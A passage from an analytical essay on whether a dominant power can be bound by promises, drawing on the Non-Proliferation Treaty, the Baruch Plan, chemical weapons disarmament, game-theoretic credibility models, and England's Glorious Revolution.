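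The other members cannot rewrite the treaty on their own either. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every state then on the IAEA's 35-member board. It takes effect only after the same kind of majority ratifies it, and it binds only the states that have ratified it. Even if 180 members wanted a deadline for disarmament, France alone could stop them. A deadline would achieve little by itself, because nobody would have the authority to rule that the five had missed it.

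### Bad faith, fear or a smaller promise

Critics say that the nuclear powers never meant to disarm. They have some good evidence, including the American closing statement at the 2026 conference: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." A remark by Christopher Ford, a former American official who rejects the World Court's reading of Article VI, also supports their case. In *Misinterpreting the NPT*, Ford (2011) said that negotiators sometimes agree on words because the words are hollow, which lets the losing side keep some dignity. He meant this as a warning against reading too much into the treaty. But if Article VI was such a gesture, the governments that drafted it knew they were offering very little.

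But bad faith does not fully explain more than half a century of policy by five governments. It does not easily explain why, around 1990, Washington and Moscow scrapped thousands of weapons and let inspectors watch some of the work.

The nuclear powers blame what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make its rivals feel less safe. American diplomats said in 1962 that no nuclear state would give up its weapons without confidence that potential aggressors were disarming too. The problem gets worse as arsenals shrink. If two rivals have 5,000 warheads each and one hides another 50, the balance hardly changes. But if both promise to go to zero and only one does, 50 hidden warheads give the other a nuclear monopoly. Inspections therefore have to become far more reliable as the last weapons disappear, and both states also have to worry about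 the other countries that have the bomb.

This is a good explanation of why reductions stopped well short of zero, but a poor one of why the five have avoided much safer steps. The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, when the United States had less to fear from rivals than at any time since 1945 and had carried out more tests than any other country. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests and that American warheads would stay reliable without testing, so security was part of their reason. But a government can report fully on its arsenal in open session, or begin negotiations, without giving up any weapons.

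Ford argues in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) that the five promised less than their critics suppose. The drafters wrote several firm obligations into the first three articles, so he reasons that they could also have required states to conclude a disarmament agreement had they wanted to. The preamble also refers to eliminating nuclear weapons under a treaty on general disarmament, and to easing international tension to make that possible.

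Ford is largely right about the wording, but his reading makes it almost impossible to show that a state has broken the promise. He says that observers must infer a government's sincerity from incomplete evidence, and that even a complete absence of negotiations need not put any particular state in breach, since it may have had no serious partner. When Kimball wrote in June 2026 that no nuclear-armed states were negotiating limits on their arsenals, all five could have offered that defence at once.

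The law professor Daniel Joyner takes nearly the opposite view in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011). According to an Arms Control Association review, he treats the treaty as a contract in which one side gave up nuclear weapons in return for the other's promises on disarmament and civil technology. On his account, the nuclear powers' failure could be serious enough to let other members suspend their own duties. In *Evaluating the NPT*, on the website New Paradigms Forum, Ford replies that the American and Soviet drafters refused to make either side's duties conditional on the other's. Joyner's remedy also has a practical flaw, because it would punish the nuclear powers by letting more countries build nuclear weapons, which most of the injured states do not want.

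These explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Fear made it dangerous to disarm first, and the loose wording let a government stop trying without clearly breaking the treaty. Bad faith may have been common, but the wording makes it very hard to prove.

### A group of rivals

The rivalry among the five limits what their record can show about self-binding by a single dominant power. A state without serious rivals couldn't plausibly claim that disarming would leave it at another state's mercy, at least until a new challenger appeared. But rivalry also produced the best results. The United States and the Soviet Union could each offer cuts that the other wanted, and each insisted on inspecting the other's. A dominant power would have no equal to make such an exchange with.

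The defects in the treaty's design apply much better to the case of a single dominant power, because they came from an interest that the five shared. American and Soviet officials wrote the main drafts together during the Cold War, since both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review Forum 68* discusses studies showing that non-proliferation was a central aim of American strategy in those years, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have described the regime as "collusion". The superpowers made the rule for other countries strict and their own vague, and kept a veto over changing either. A single dominant power would have the same incentive and wouldn't need another power's agreement to act on it.

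### Why the others stayed

Most non-nuclear states would gain from the treaty even if the five never disarmed, because they usually worry more about a neighbour's bomb than about Britain's or China's. Argentina and Brazil, for example, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants, several years before either joined the treaty. Membership also makes it easier to buy reactors and fuel. Scheinman lists other reasons so few states have built the bomb, including a widely shared norm against it, cooperation among the major powers, and the American promise to defend allies. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons adds that the United States worked hard to persuade and press others to join, and that states with close ties to it tended to join sooner.

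Leaving the treaty can also be dangerous. Iran has had more cause for complaint than most members, because the United States and Israel bombed nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that a member of Iran's parliament introduced a bill to withdraw in March 2026, and that the spokesman of the parliament's national security commission said the treaty "has had no benefit for us". Iranian MPs were still debating withdrawal in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), but Iran had not left.

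Analysts interviewed for DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) give several reasons for Iran to stay in the treaty. Israel and the United States could use the required three months' notice to prepare another attack, and they and others would probably take the notice as a sign that Iran wanted a bomb. Withdrawal could also make it harder for Russia to continue its work on Iran's civil reactors. Iran gains more by threatening to leave, and by restricting inspections while it stays in, because its opponents then remain unsure of its capabilities and intentions. North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal, and some United Nations documents still treat its status as uncertain.

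Most states would hurt themselves more than the five nuclear-weapon states by leaving the treaty, so the fact that they stay is weak evidence that they think the bargain is fair. This also explains why the five have faced so few consequences for neglecting Article VI, since leaving is the obvious way to punish them.

### Would disarmament strengthen non-proliferation?

Diplomats often say that the nuclear powers endanger the treaty when they neglect disarmament. In June 2026 Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, said it was "simply wrong" for them to assume that others would keep their obligations regardless, according to IPS's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (2026). Others think that disarmament makes no difference to whether states seek the bomb. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, noticed that both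 sides usually treated the answer as obvious, and tried to set out every argument for and against a link. He sorted them by whether they relied on security, institutions, norms, domestic politics or psychology.

*Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a shorter version of the argument published by the Belfer Center, gives more detail on how a nuclear state can undermine nonproliferation. It can directly prompt another country to build a bomb, and Indian officials have often named China's weapons as a reason for their own. It can also do harm indirectly, if resentful governments refuse to help enforce the treaty against a third country. Sceptics reply that most states that want the bomb are thinking about a local rival that does not have one. Some even expect disarmament to backfire, because an American ally that doubts its protection may want its own weapons. Knopf's research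 on security guarantees suggests that allies care less about the size of the American arsenal than about the quality of their relationship with Washington.

Knopf concluded that visible commitment to disarmament would probably increase support for non-proliferation, but only modestly. He thought resentment of unfairness was the most powerful mechanism. The five nuclear powers have asked other members to accept more intrusive inspections and limits on producing nuclear fuel, and those members object to taking on new duties while the five neglect their duty to disarm. However, Knopf based his conclusions on a careful comparison of arguments and left most of the testing to others.

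In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (2016), Matthew Kroenig found no statistical relationship between the size of the American arsenal and whether other states sought or acquired nuclear weapons, or how they voted on proliferation in the Security Council. This seriously weakens the claim that American cuts will by themselves discourage other countries from building bombs. It is less damaging to Knopf, who had already argued that non-nuclear states pay little attention to the number of warheads and look instead for signs that the nuclear powers intend to rely on the weapons less, such as ratifying the test ban. There have been too few such signs to test this idea well.

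The indirect link is harder to test because governments have reasons to misreport their motives. Complaining about Article VI is more respectable than admitting to commercial reasons for avoiding stricter inspections, and Ford suspects that many such complaints are excuses. On the present evidence, disarmament probably has little effect on whether a determined government seeks the bomb, though it may have more effect on whether other governments agree to tighter rules.

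### The ban treaty as a protest

Many non-nuclear states have protested without leaving. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021 and has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The rules are the same for everyone who joins. A nuclear-armed state could join before disarming, but it would have to take its weapons out of service at once and destroy them on a fixed timetable, which the members limited to ten years in 2022.

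No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear weapons ban treaty. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection, have not joined either. Rauf writes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has sent observers to the members' meetings, and that France has pressed other governments to stay away from the treaty. The treaty therefore mostly binds states that had already renounced nuclear weapons.

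Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty hope to make nuclear weapons shameful, much as earlier campaigns did with landmines. The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Members also agreed to set up an international mechanism for helping victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

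The campaign has had little influence on the nuclear powers so far. Even a sympathetic speaker told the conference that the treaty, though it had reinforced norms against nuclear threats and testing, had not put "adequate pressure" on the states with the weapons (Arms Control Association, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit*, 2026). Governments can also counter the campaign by criticizing the treaty. In an experiment with 1,219 Americans, Herzog and Baron found that such criticism increased opposition to the treaty, especially when the criticism concerned security or the treaty's design, but did little to change people's underlying dislike of nuclear arms. Shame may still work slowly, but it needs a public that cares about the issue and can influence its government. At least two of the five governments, Russia's and China's, face few such constraints.

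### Who goes first? The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up all its nuclear weapons. In November 1945, when no other country had any, it joined Britain and Canada in calling for "international action" to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy, as NIPP (2025) recounts. The United Nations set up a commission, and in June 1946 the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to it.

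Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to processing plants, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining secrets only once this system was working.

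The plan was bolder than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the United States would eventually have faced the same inspections as every other country, with no veto to protect itself. But the timing was unequal. Until the last stage, the United States would have kept its bombs while other countries opened their territory and gave up their programmes, and it would have had a large say in deciding when the controls were good enough.

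Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning the bomb and destroy all existing weapons within three months after it took effect. Controls could follow, and the Security Council veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy at the time.

Each government was asking the other to take the main risk. If the process had broken down halfway through Baruch's stages, the United States would still have had its bombs and might have learned where Soviet industry was, while the Soviet Union would have had neither a bomb nor a programme to build one. If it had broken down halfway through Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their weapons with no way to check for a secret Soviet programme. Swapping small concessions, as the two countries later did with missiles, would have been difficult because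 the American lead consisted of a handful of weapons and the knowledge of how to make them, and that knowledge could not be taken back once another country had it.

The commission approved a version of the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go into effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Stalin might have refused any plan, whatever its order of steps, since he had started a crash programme a year before the talks and disliked foreign inspectors. But even a much more trusting Soviet leader would have had good reason to refuse this one, because it depended on the United States keeping its promise after everyone else had lost the means to respond to a breach.

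### The same rule for everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids its members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Members that had them were supposed to declare their stocks and destroy them within ten years, or fifteen with an extension, while international inspectors watched. It has 193 members. Israel signed the convention but never ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined.

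Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, but because there was a deadline, everyone could see that they were late, and they had to explain the delay and report their progress. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, far more than states have achieved under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

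The result is weaker evidence that equal rules can bind the strong than it may seem, because the strong did not much want these weapons. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, long before the convention existed. Chemical weapons are awkward to use against a prepared army, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attack. The convention did not require a great power to give up the basis of its military position, though it probably made destruction more complete and easier to verify, and helped persuade Russia to take part.

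Powerful members have kept some privileges too. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. In 2002 the United States forced out the head of the convention's inspection agency, José Bustani, who had been trying to bring Iraq into the convention. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and only a three-quarters vote of the agency's executive council can stop it, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Penalties for serious breaches still depend on the Security Council. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the agency's investigators later found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. When joint investigators from the agency and the United Nations blamed Syria in 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

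Equal rules work much less well without inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also applies one rule to all its members, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then ran a huge secret programme, which President Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

People who design new controls sometimes cite the nuclear and chemical treaties together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), for example, names both as models for a system that would stop anyone from training dangerously powerful AI. But the treaties differ on whether the states that enforce the ban must also obey it.

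### What unequal obligations can sustain

Unequal obligations can keep weaker states from acquiring a weapon for decades if each has its own reasons to go without it. They have not made strong states give up a weapon they value. The treaty's record doesn't prove that equal obligations would have done so, since the five nuclear powers would probably have refused to accept them. In 1968 the realistic alternative may have been a world with more nuclear-armed states and no disarmament pledge.

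The inequality has done harm mainly by making the rules harder to strengthen. States that feel cheated have mostly kept the promises they made, but they are less willing to make new ones. This reluctance matters more if their other reasons for going without the bomb weaken. A country that relied on an American guarantee has less reason to stay non-nuclear once it doubts the guarantee, and a disarmament pledge it stopped believing long ago will not reassure it.

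## Who can restrain a power that nobody can punish?

The five nuclear-weapon states could neglect Article VI because no one could punish them for it. Philosophers recognised the same problem within single countries long before anyone studied it between states. Economists and political scientists have since worked out fairly exact conditions under which a powerful ruler keeps promises.

### Hobbes's sovereign

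The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that no law could bind a supreme ruler, because "he that can bind, can release". He argued in *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that the sovereign makes the laws and can repeal any that become troublesome, and that someone who can be free whenever he likes is already free. In the same way, a man who promises himself to give up wine can always release himself from the promise. The argument applies to a ruling assembly as much as to a king.

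In a later chapter of *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes rejected the idea of putting a judge over the sovereign. A judge with the power to punish the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need another judge, and so on without end.

If Hobbes is right, a sovereign has no legal superior, but it may still face consequences for breaking its promises. The Stuart kings could dismiss judges who ruled against them, yet lenders still refused them money. Restraint depends on whether anyone can impose such consequences, whatever the law allows.

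The American legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011) found a similar regress in modern explanations of why constitutions last. These explanations usually rely on institutions such as courts, federalism or the separation of powers. But the same question then applies to the institutions, because politicians strong enough to break the original promise may also be strong enough to override the institution that protects it. The United States overrode the WTO's appeals system in this way.

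### Guards in a circle

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the regress in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He thought that guardians clearly need watching, but that this was no reason to despair. His title comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who did despair, warning husbands that it was useless to set guards over their wives because nobody could trust the guards either. A character in Plato's *The Republic* finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard at all.

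Hurwicz began by distinguishing the game a lawmaker wants people to play, which contains only legal moves, from the "true game" they actually play, which also contains illegal ones. Enforcement succeeds if people do better in the true game by obeying the law. Economists often call an arrangement self-enforcing when no participant can gain by changing course alone. Hurwicz objected that they usually reach this result by counting only the legal moves. A treaty may likewise look stable because its drafters overlooked something a powerful member could do.

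Hurwicz answered the regress by arguing that guards can watch one another. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so nobody needs a fourth guard. Hurwicz said this works provided that "watching" means succeeding in keeping the other guard honest.

The guards may rob the treasury together. Suppose three guards protect treasure worth 90, and each guard's job is worth 25. A guard who stole alone would lose the job, but a three-way split gives each guard 30, and the only people in a position to report the theft are the guards who took part. Hurwicz described a real agency in which officials took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Senior judicial officials eventually stopped this with a sting operation. They had no share in the bribes, and the arrests helped their careers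 and protected them from blame, so they need not have been more honest than anyone else.

The circle also fails if one guard is much stronger than the others. Guard 2 may see guard 1 carrying off the treasure but be able only to complain. This is the more serious problem in restraining a dominant power. When the United States ignored the World Court's judgment on Nicaragua, other states saw it but could not make it comply.

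Hurwicz had other reasons for optimism about domestic politics, but they apply poorly to relations between states. Voters can act as the top guardians by removing a corrupt official's superiors, but foreigners have no vote in the country that dominates them. Some people in authority, whom Hurwicz called "intervenors", are honest enough to stop corruption even when they could gain by joining in, though he admitted that they may be rare. He also mentioned devices that need no guard, such as the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit.

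### What a broken promise costs

A ruler who will deal with the same people again may keep a promise for selfish reasons. Game theorists write the condition for this as

G ≤ δL/(1 − δ)

where G is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, and L is the loss that others can impose on the promise-breaker in every later period. The Greek letter δ (delta) is the weight the promise-breaker gives to the next period compared with the present one, and lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, losing 10 next year is as bad as losing 9 today.

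The right-hand side is the sum of all future losses. The loss in the next period counts as δL, the one after that as δ²L, and so on forever, which adds up to δL/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.9, the sum is nine times L.

Suppose a strong state could gain 10 by breaking a promise, and its discount factor δ is 0.9. If the other states can make it lose 2 in every later period, its total discounted loss would be 18, so it keeps its word. If it then grows more dominant and the others can make it lose only 0.5 per period, the total falls to 4.5 and it breaks the promise. The state is no greedier or less patient than before, and its leaders may be the same people. The promise fails once the loss per period drops below about 1.1.

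The condition is easy to extend to other cases.

| Situation | Cost of breaking the promise | Gain | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can impose 2 per period | 18 | 10 | Yes |
| Others can impose 0.5 per period | 4.5 | 10 | No |
| Others can impose 2, but a crisis lowers δ to 0.8 | 8 | 10 | No |
| Others can impose 0.5 for three periods, then 2 | 14.3 | 10 | Yes |
| Others can impose 2 for three periods, then 0.5 | 8.2 | 10 | No |

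The third case is the rulers North and Weingast described, who defaulted when they were fighting for survival. In the fourth case, a dominant power expects to decline, which Ikenberry also thought would encourage restraint. It keeps its promise because other states will eventually be able to punish it for any breach, provided they still remember it.

In the last and most worrying case, the other states can still do as much harm as they could at the start, but everyone expects them to lose that ability soon. That expectation is enough to break the promise immediately, before the strong state has become dominant.

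The formula assumes that others notice the breach, agree that it was one, and keep punishing it even though doing so usually leaves them worse off too. It also treats G as fixed, though a dominant power can often gain more from a breach than a middling one.

### When power is about to shift

States that expect a rival to become dominant may not wait to see how it will behave. Many scholars explain wars by uncertainty, since a government that misjudges its rival's strength or determination may offer too little to keep the peace. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that two states can also go to war when each knows everything relevant about the other.

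War between a rising state and a declining one destroys some of what they are fighting over, so there is always a peaceful division that would leave both better off. Powell argues that they may still fight if the rising state cannot credibly promise the declining one a large enough share. Once the rising state has become stronger, it will want to renegotiate, and nothing will stop it.

In a simple example, two states share a benefit of 1 in every period and have a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war would permanently give the stream to the winner but destroy a fifth of its value. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to it. After one period, its chance of winning will fall to 0.2 and the rising state's will increase from 0.3 to 0.8.

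To keep the peace, the rising state must offer the declining state at least 5.6. It can give up everything in the current period, which is worth 1. From the next period, however, it could get 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 by fighting, so it will never settle for less, and it can promise the declining state only the remaining 3.6. Discounted to the present, this is worth 3.24. The best credible offer is therefore 4.24, which is less than 5.6, so the declining state attacks. The war leaves the two states with a total of 8 instead of 10.

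If its chance of winning were going to reach only 0.5, the rising state could credibly offer up to 6.4 and there would be no need to fight. Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is large and fast compared with what peace would save. If the states are very patient, the declining state will fight when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys.

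*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states may want the rising one to guarantee its future good behaviour, but both know that even a sincere guarantee will be worthless once that state is dominant. In Powell's account of the 1930s, more information made war more likely. Britain had been unsure how much Hitler wanted, and as it became more certain, it concluded that it could not satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east.

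Powell proved a result about a model and illustrated it with history, so his result does not establish how often such wars happen. Britain, for instance, let the United States overtake it without a fight. The model would not predict a war in that case, because the shift took decades and a war over Canada would have done Britain great harm.

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asked why a rising state doesn't agree to limit its rise. States have created demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes to reassure their neighbours. In the example, a rising state that could limit its chance of winning to 0.6 would avoid the war and could get about 4.4, compared with an expected 2.4 from fighting. Chadefaux concluded that shifts in power lead to war only when states can't bargain over power itself, or think they would lose too much by doing so. This is probably the best argument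 for real self-binding in the literature, because the strong state gains from it even if it doesn't expect to decline later. But it applies only where the source of power can be limited. Governments can cap missiles or keep troops out of a border zone, but no state has found a way to give up a fast-growing economy or a scientific discovery.

### Favouring some victims over others

The loss L depends on how many states join in the punishment. Suppose that ten states can each make a promise-breaker lose 0.2 per period. If all ten do so, L is 2 and the promise holds comfortably. It still holds with six, but with five the total loss over time is only 9, less than the gain of 10 from breaking the promise. A dominant power can therefore gain by breaking its promise if half of the other states stay out, even if it is weaker than all of them combined.

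*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats limits on a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. In an example with two groups of citizens, A and B, the ruler falls if both resist but can defeat either group alone. A group loses 1 by resisting, and the ruler is trying to take 3 from each. Each group would accept losing 1 to keep 3, but only if it expects the other to resist too. If A resists alone, it loses 4 instead of the 3 it would lose by submitting. So the citizens may all resist or all submit, and either outcome is stable once everybody expects it.

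A cleverer ruler robs only one of them. He takes 3 from A and gives 1 of it to B. B would lose 1 by resisting and would also lose its gift, so it does nothing. A knows B won't help and gives in, and the ruler keeps 2 with no risk to his throne. Better communication would not help A, because B now benefits from A's defeat.

B might still help A if it expected to be robbed next. With a δ of 0.9, a loss of 3 in the next period is equivalent to a loss of 2.7 today, and B loses only 2 by resisting. Looking just one period ahead, B should therefore side with A if it puts its chance of being the next victim above about three in four. A ruler can keep B from resisting by convincing it that the chance is lower.

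The last Stuart kings tried this. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to many English towns to shut its Whig opponents out of Parliament. These towns returned 104 members, only one of them a Whig. The Tories, who supported the Crown, had little reason to object. But between 1686 and 1688 James II turned on the Tories too, and the two parties joined forces to remove him. In terms of the model, his mistake was to rob B (the Tories) before he had finished with A (the Whigs). North and Weingast thought he would have faced few checks if he had succeeded in shutting out his opponents.

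Weingast thought that citizens rarely solve this problem spontaneously, because each group has its own idea of what counts as an abuse. They need to agree beforehand on which acts they will all resist, including acts that hurt only some of them. A constitution can supply that agreement. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, develop the idea for societies without a strong central enforcer, in which ordinary people punish wrongdoers by refusing to deal with them. This works only if people share a standard for what deserves punishment and some institution can tell them clearly how it applies.

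The terms of the constitution matter too, because a clear standard is not enough if B still gains from A's loss. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a lasting constitution must also lower the stakes of politics. Their example is the American rule that the government must pay for private property it takes, which limits what one group can gain by using the state against another. *The logic of commitment*, a chapter from a book on the rule of law, similarly argues that the more equally law treats people, the easier they find it to sustain. Such agreements are still fragile. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) report an estimated half-life of sixteen years for democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005.

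Weingast's model fits the behaviour of states towards a dominant power well. When Trump imposed his tariffs in 2025, for example, Japan and the European Union each made a separate deal. A government that gets a slightly better rate than its competitors could lose that advantage by standing up for them. The vague wording of Article VI causes a different problem, because non-nuclear states have no clear breach to protest against together.

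States also lack some advantages that citizens have. When Whigs and Tories united, they could replace James with another king. States that unite against a dominant power can raise tariffs or close its bases, but the power will remain, and it will know which states joined.

### Supporters who can depose the ruler

Even a tyrant depends on other people to fight and govern for him. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) asked how a leader can recruit them. He observed that a leader needs supporters most before he wins, and would rather not pay them afterwards. If they foresee this, they won't fight for him.

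In Myerson's model, the ruler of an island collects an income and promises a share of it to captains who help him fight off occasional challengers. Myerson compared what happens when three kinds of ruler cheat a captain. An absolute ruler's captains never speak to one another, so only the cheated captain deserts. A ruler with a "weak court" brings his captains together, so they all hear about the cheating and refuse to fight the next challenger. The captains in a "strong court" can remove the ruler at once.

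In his numerical example, the island yields 90 a year and a challenger arrives about once every five years. When rival leaders can also recruit freely, each leader ends up with 30 captains, and each captain must receive 2.5 a year for fighting to be worthwhile. The ruler therefore pays his captains 75 a year and keeps 15. His position is worth 100 to him after allowing for the risk of defeat and discounting later income.

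A ruler with a weak court could do much better by cheating everyone. He would keep all 90 a year until the next challenger threw him out, which is worth 360. The captains know this, so he can't recruit any. A ruler with a strong court would lose everything the moment he cheated, so he is content with his 100, the captains trust him, and he wins power. An absolute ruler does worst, since he can't raise a force once his rivals have more than about 12 captains.

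A delayed punishment may therefore be useless even when it is certain and severe. The weak court guarantees that the ruler will eventually fall, but only after he has profited for several years. Unlike most theories of limited government, the model also explains why an ambitious leader would willingly create a body that can depose him.

The court protects only the courtiers. Myerson says that the essential contract is between the leader and his active supporters, not with the population. A court may even hold a ruler to a promise to share out what he has stolen from other people. The leader submits to a court because he has rivals and needs to recruit supporters to fight them. If nobody could ever challenge him again, he would have no more battles to recruit for and would lose this reason to submit.

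Dragu and Polborn found a more modest version of the same dependence inside governments. A ruler who wants an illegal policy needs officials to carry it out, and they can do so slowly and badly. He may then prefer a legal policy that they will carry out energetically. But the officials face Weingast's problem, because an official who stalls alone is easy to replace. How much the law restrains the ruler therefore depends on what officials expect one another to do.

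A dominant state's own legislators, officials and soldiers act as its captains, along with any allies whose help it needs. The domestic court is sometimes strong, as when Trump obeyed the Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs after ignoring the WTO's rules. Foreign allies are at best a weak court. They can refuse to help next time, as Turkey did over Iraq in 2003, but they cannot remove an American president, and the United States will need them less often as it grows stronger.

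### England after 1688

England's Glorious Revolution is the standard historical test of these ideas. If Parliament's new powers made the government's promises more credible, lenders should have been willing to lend it more money at lower interest rates. The figures below come from North and Weingast.

| Date | Government debt | Interest on government loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6 to 30 per cent, for small short-term loans |
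| 1693–95 | £8.4 million | 14 per cent on two long-term loans, 8 per cent on another |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3 per cent |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million | 5 per cent |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3 per cent |

The British government's debt rose from 2 or 3 per cent of national income to about 40 per cent in nine years. A borrower who wants much more money normally has to pay a higher interest rate, but the government eventually paid a lower one. North and Weingast took this as a sign that lenders thought default had become much less likely.

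New arrangements made default harder. Parliament set aside the revenue from particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, so the king could no longer decide every year whether to pay. The Bank of England, founded in 1694 by subscribers to one of these loans, managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the government would have lost its main source of new money. In the formula's terms, a default would now have brought a large and almost immediate loss.

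Other economic historians doubt that the Revolution reassured lenders so much. In a working paper subtitled *Evidence on the Relation between Institutions and the Cost of Capital*, Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the risk premium on British government debt, the extra interest lenders demand for the risk of not being repaid, stayed high after the Revolution and even rose for some decades. For much of the eighteenth century, interest rates rose and fell with wars and political instability. In the 2006 published version, they added that British rates moved together with Dutch ones, so some of the long fall in British rates probably had nothing to do with Parliament.

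North and Weingast's table partly supports the critics. The government was paying 14 per cent interest in 1693 and 1694, after the new constitution was in place, and the rate took almost forty years to fall to 3 per cent. The historian Anne Murphy argues that faith in Parliament's ability to honour its debts had fallen by 1696. Others have pointed out that every reform on North and Weingast's list had some precedent before 1688. The higher taxes that Parliament voted would also have helped to lower the rate.

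Cox's *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* accepts some of this criticism but still defends the Revolution as a turning point, crediting a different set of reforms. The rapid growth of the debt needs explaining, since people lent voluntarily in the 1690s, whereas the early Stuarts had forced them to lend. Most likely, the reforms soon made large loans possible, but lenders demanded high interest rates until they had seen the arrangement survive. Parliament's power to punish the Crown protected them only if it lasted, and the exiled Stuarts, who had French support, might have come back. A restored king would have felt little obligation to repay money that his enemies had borrowed to fight him.

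The makeup of Parliament also mattered. David Stasavage argued in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003) that the power to veto a default protected creditors only if those who held it wanted repayment. He found that the government's credit became secure once the Whigs, who had close ties to its creditors, dominated Parliament.

Parliament could threaten the Crown only because the Crown was already fairly weak. North and Weingast thought the king nearly won the struggles of the seventeenth century, and probably would have with a standing army like those of France and Spain. England is therefore good evidence that a ruler's promises become more believable when other people can punish him, but it offers much less hope that people can gain that power after a ruler has become too strong to challenge.

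### Do constitutions bind their makers?

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster popularised the idea of constitutions as self-binding but later came to doubt it. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he compared constitutions to the rope with which Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast, so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. By the time of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he had accepted the historian Jens Arup Seip's objection that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others.

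Elster had two main reasons for changing his mind. First, the people who write a constitution are usually a temporary majority, and they use it to restrict their opponents and successors. Unlike Ulysses, who was bound by his own rope, they may be dead or out of office before the constitution prevents anyone from doing anything. Second, a society, unlike a person, has almost nothing outside itself that it could rely on to hold it to its commitments. This brings back Hobbes's objection, since a nation that can adopt a constitution can also abolish it.

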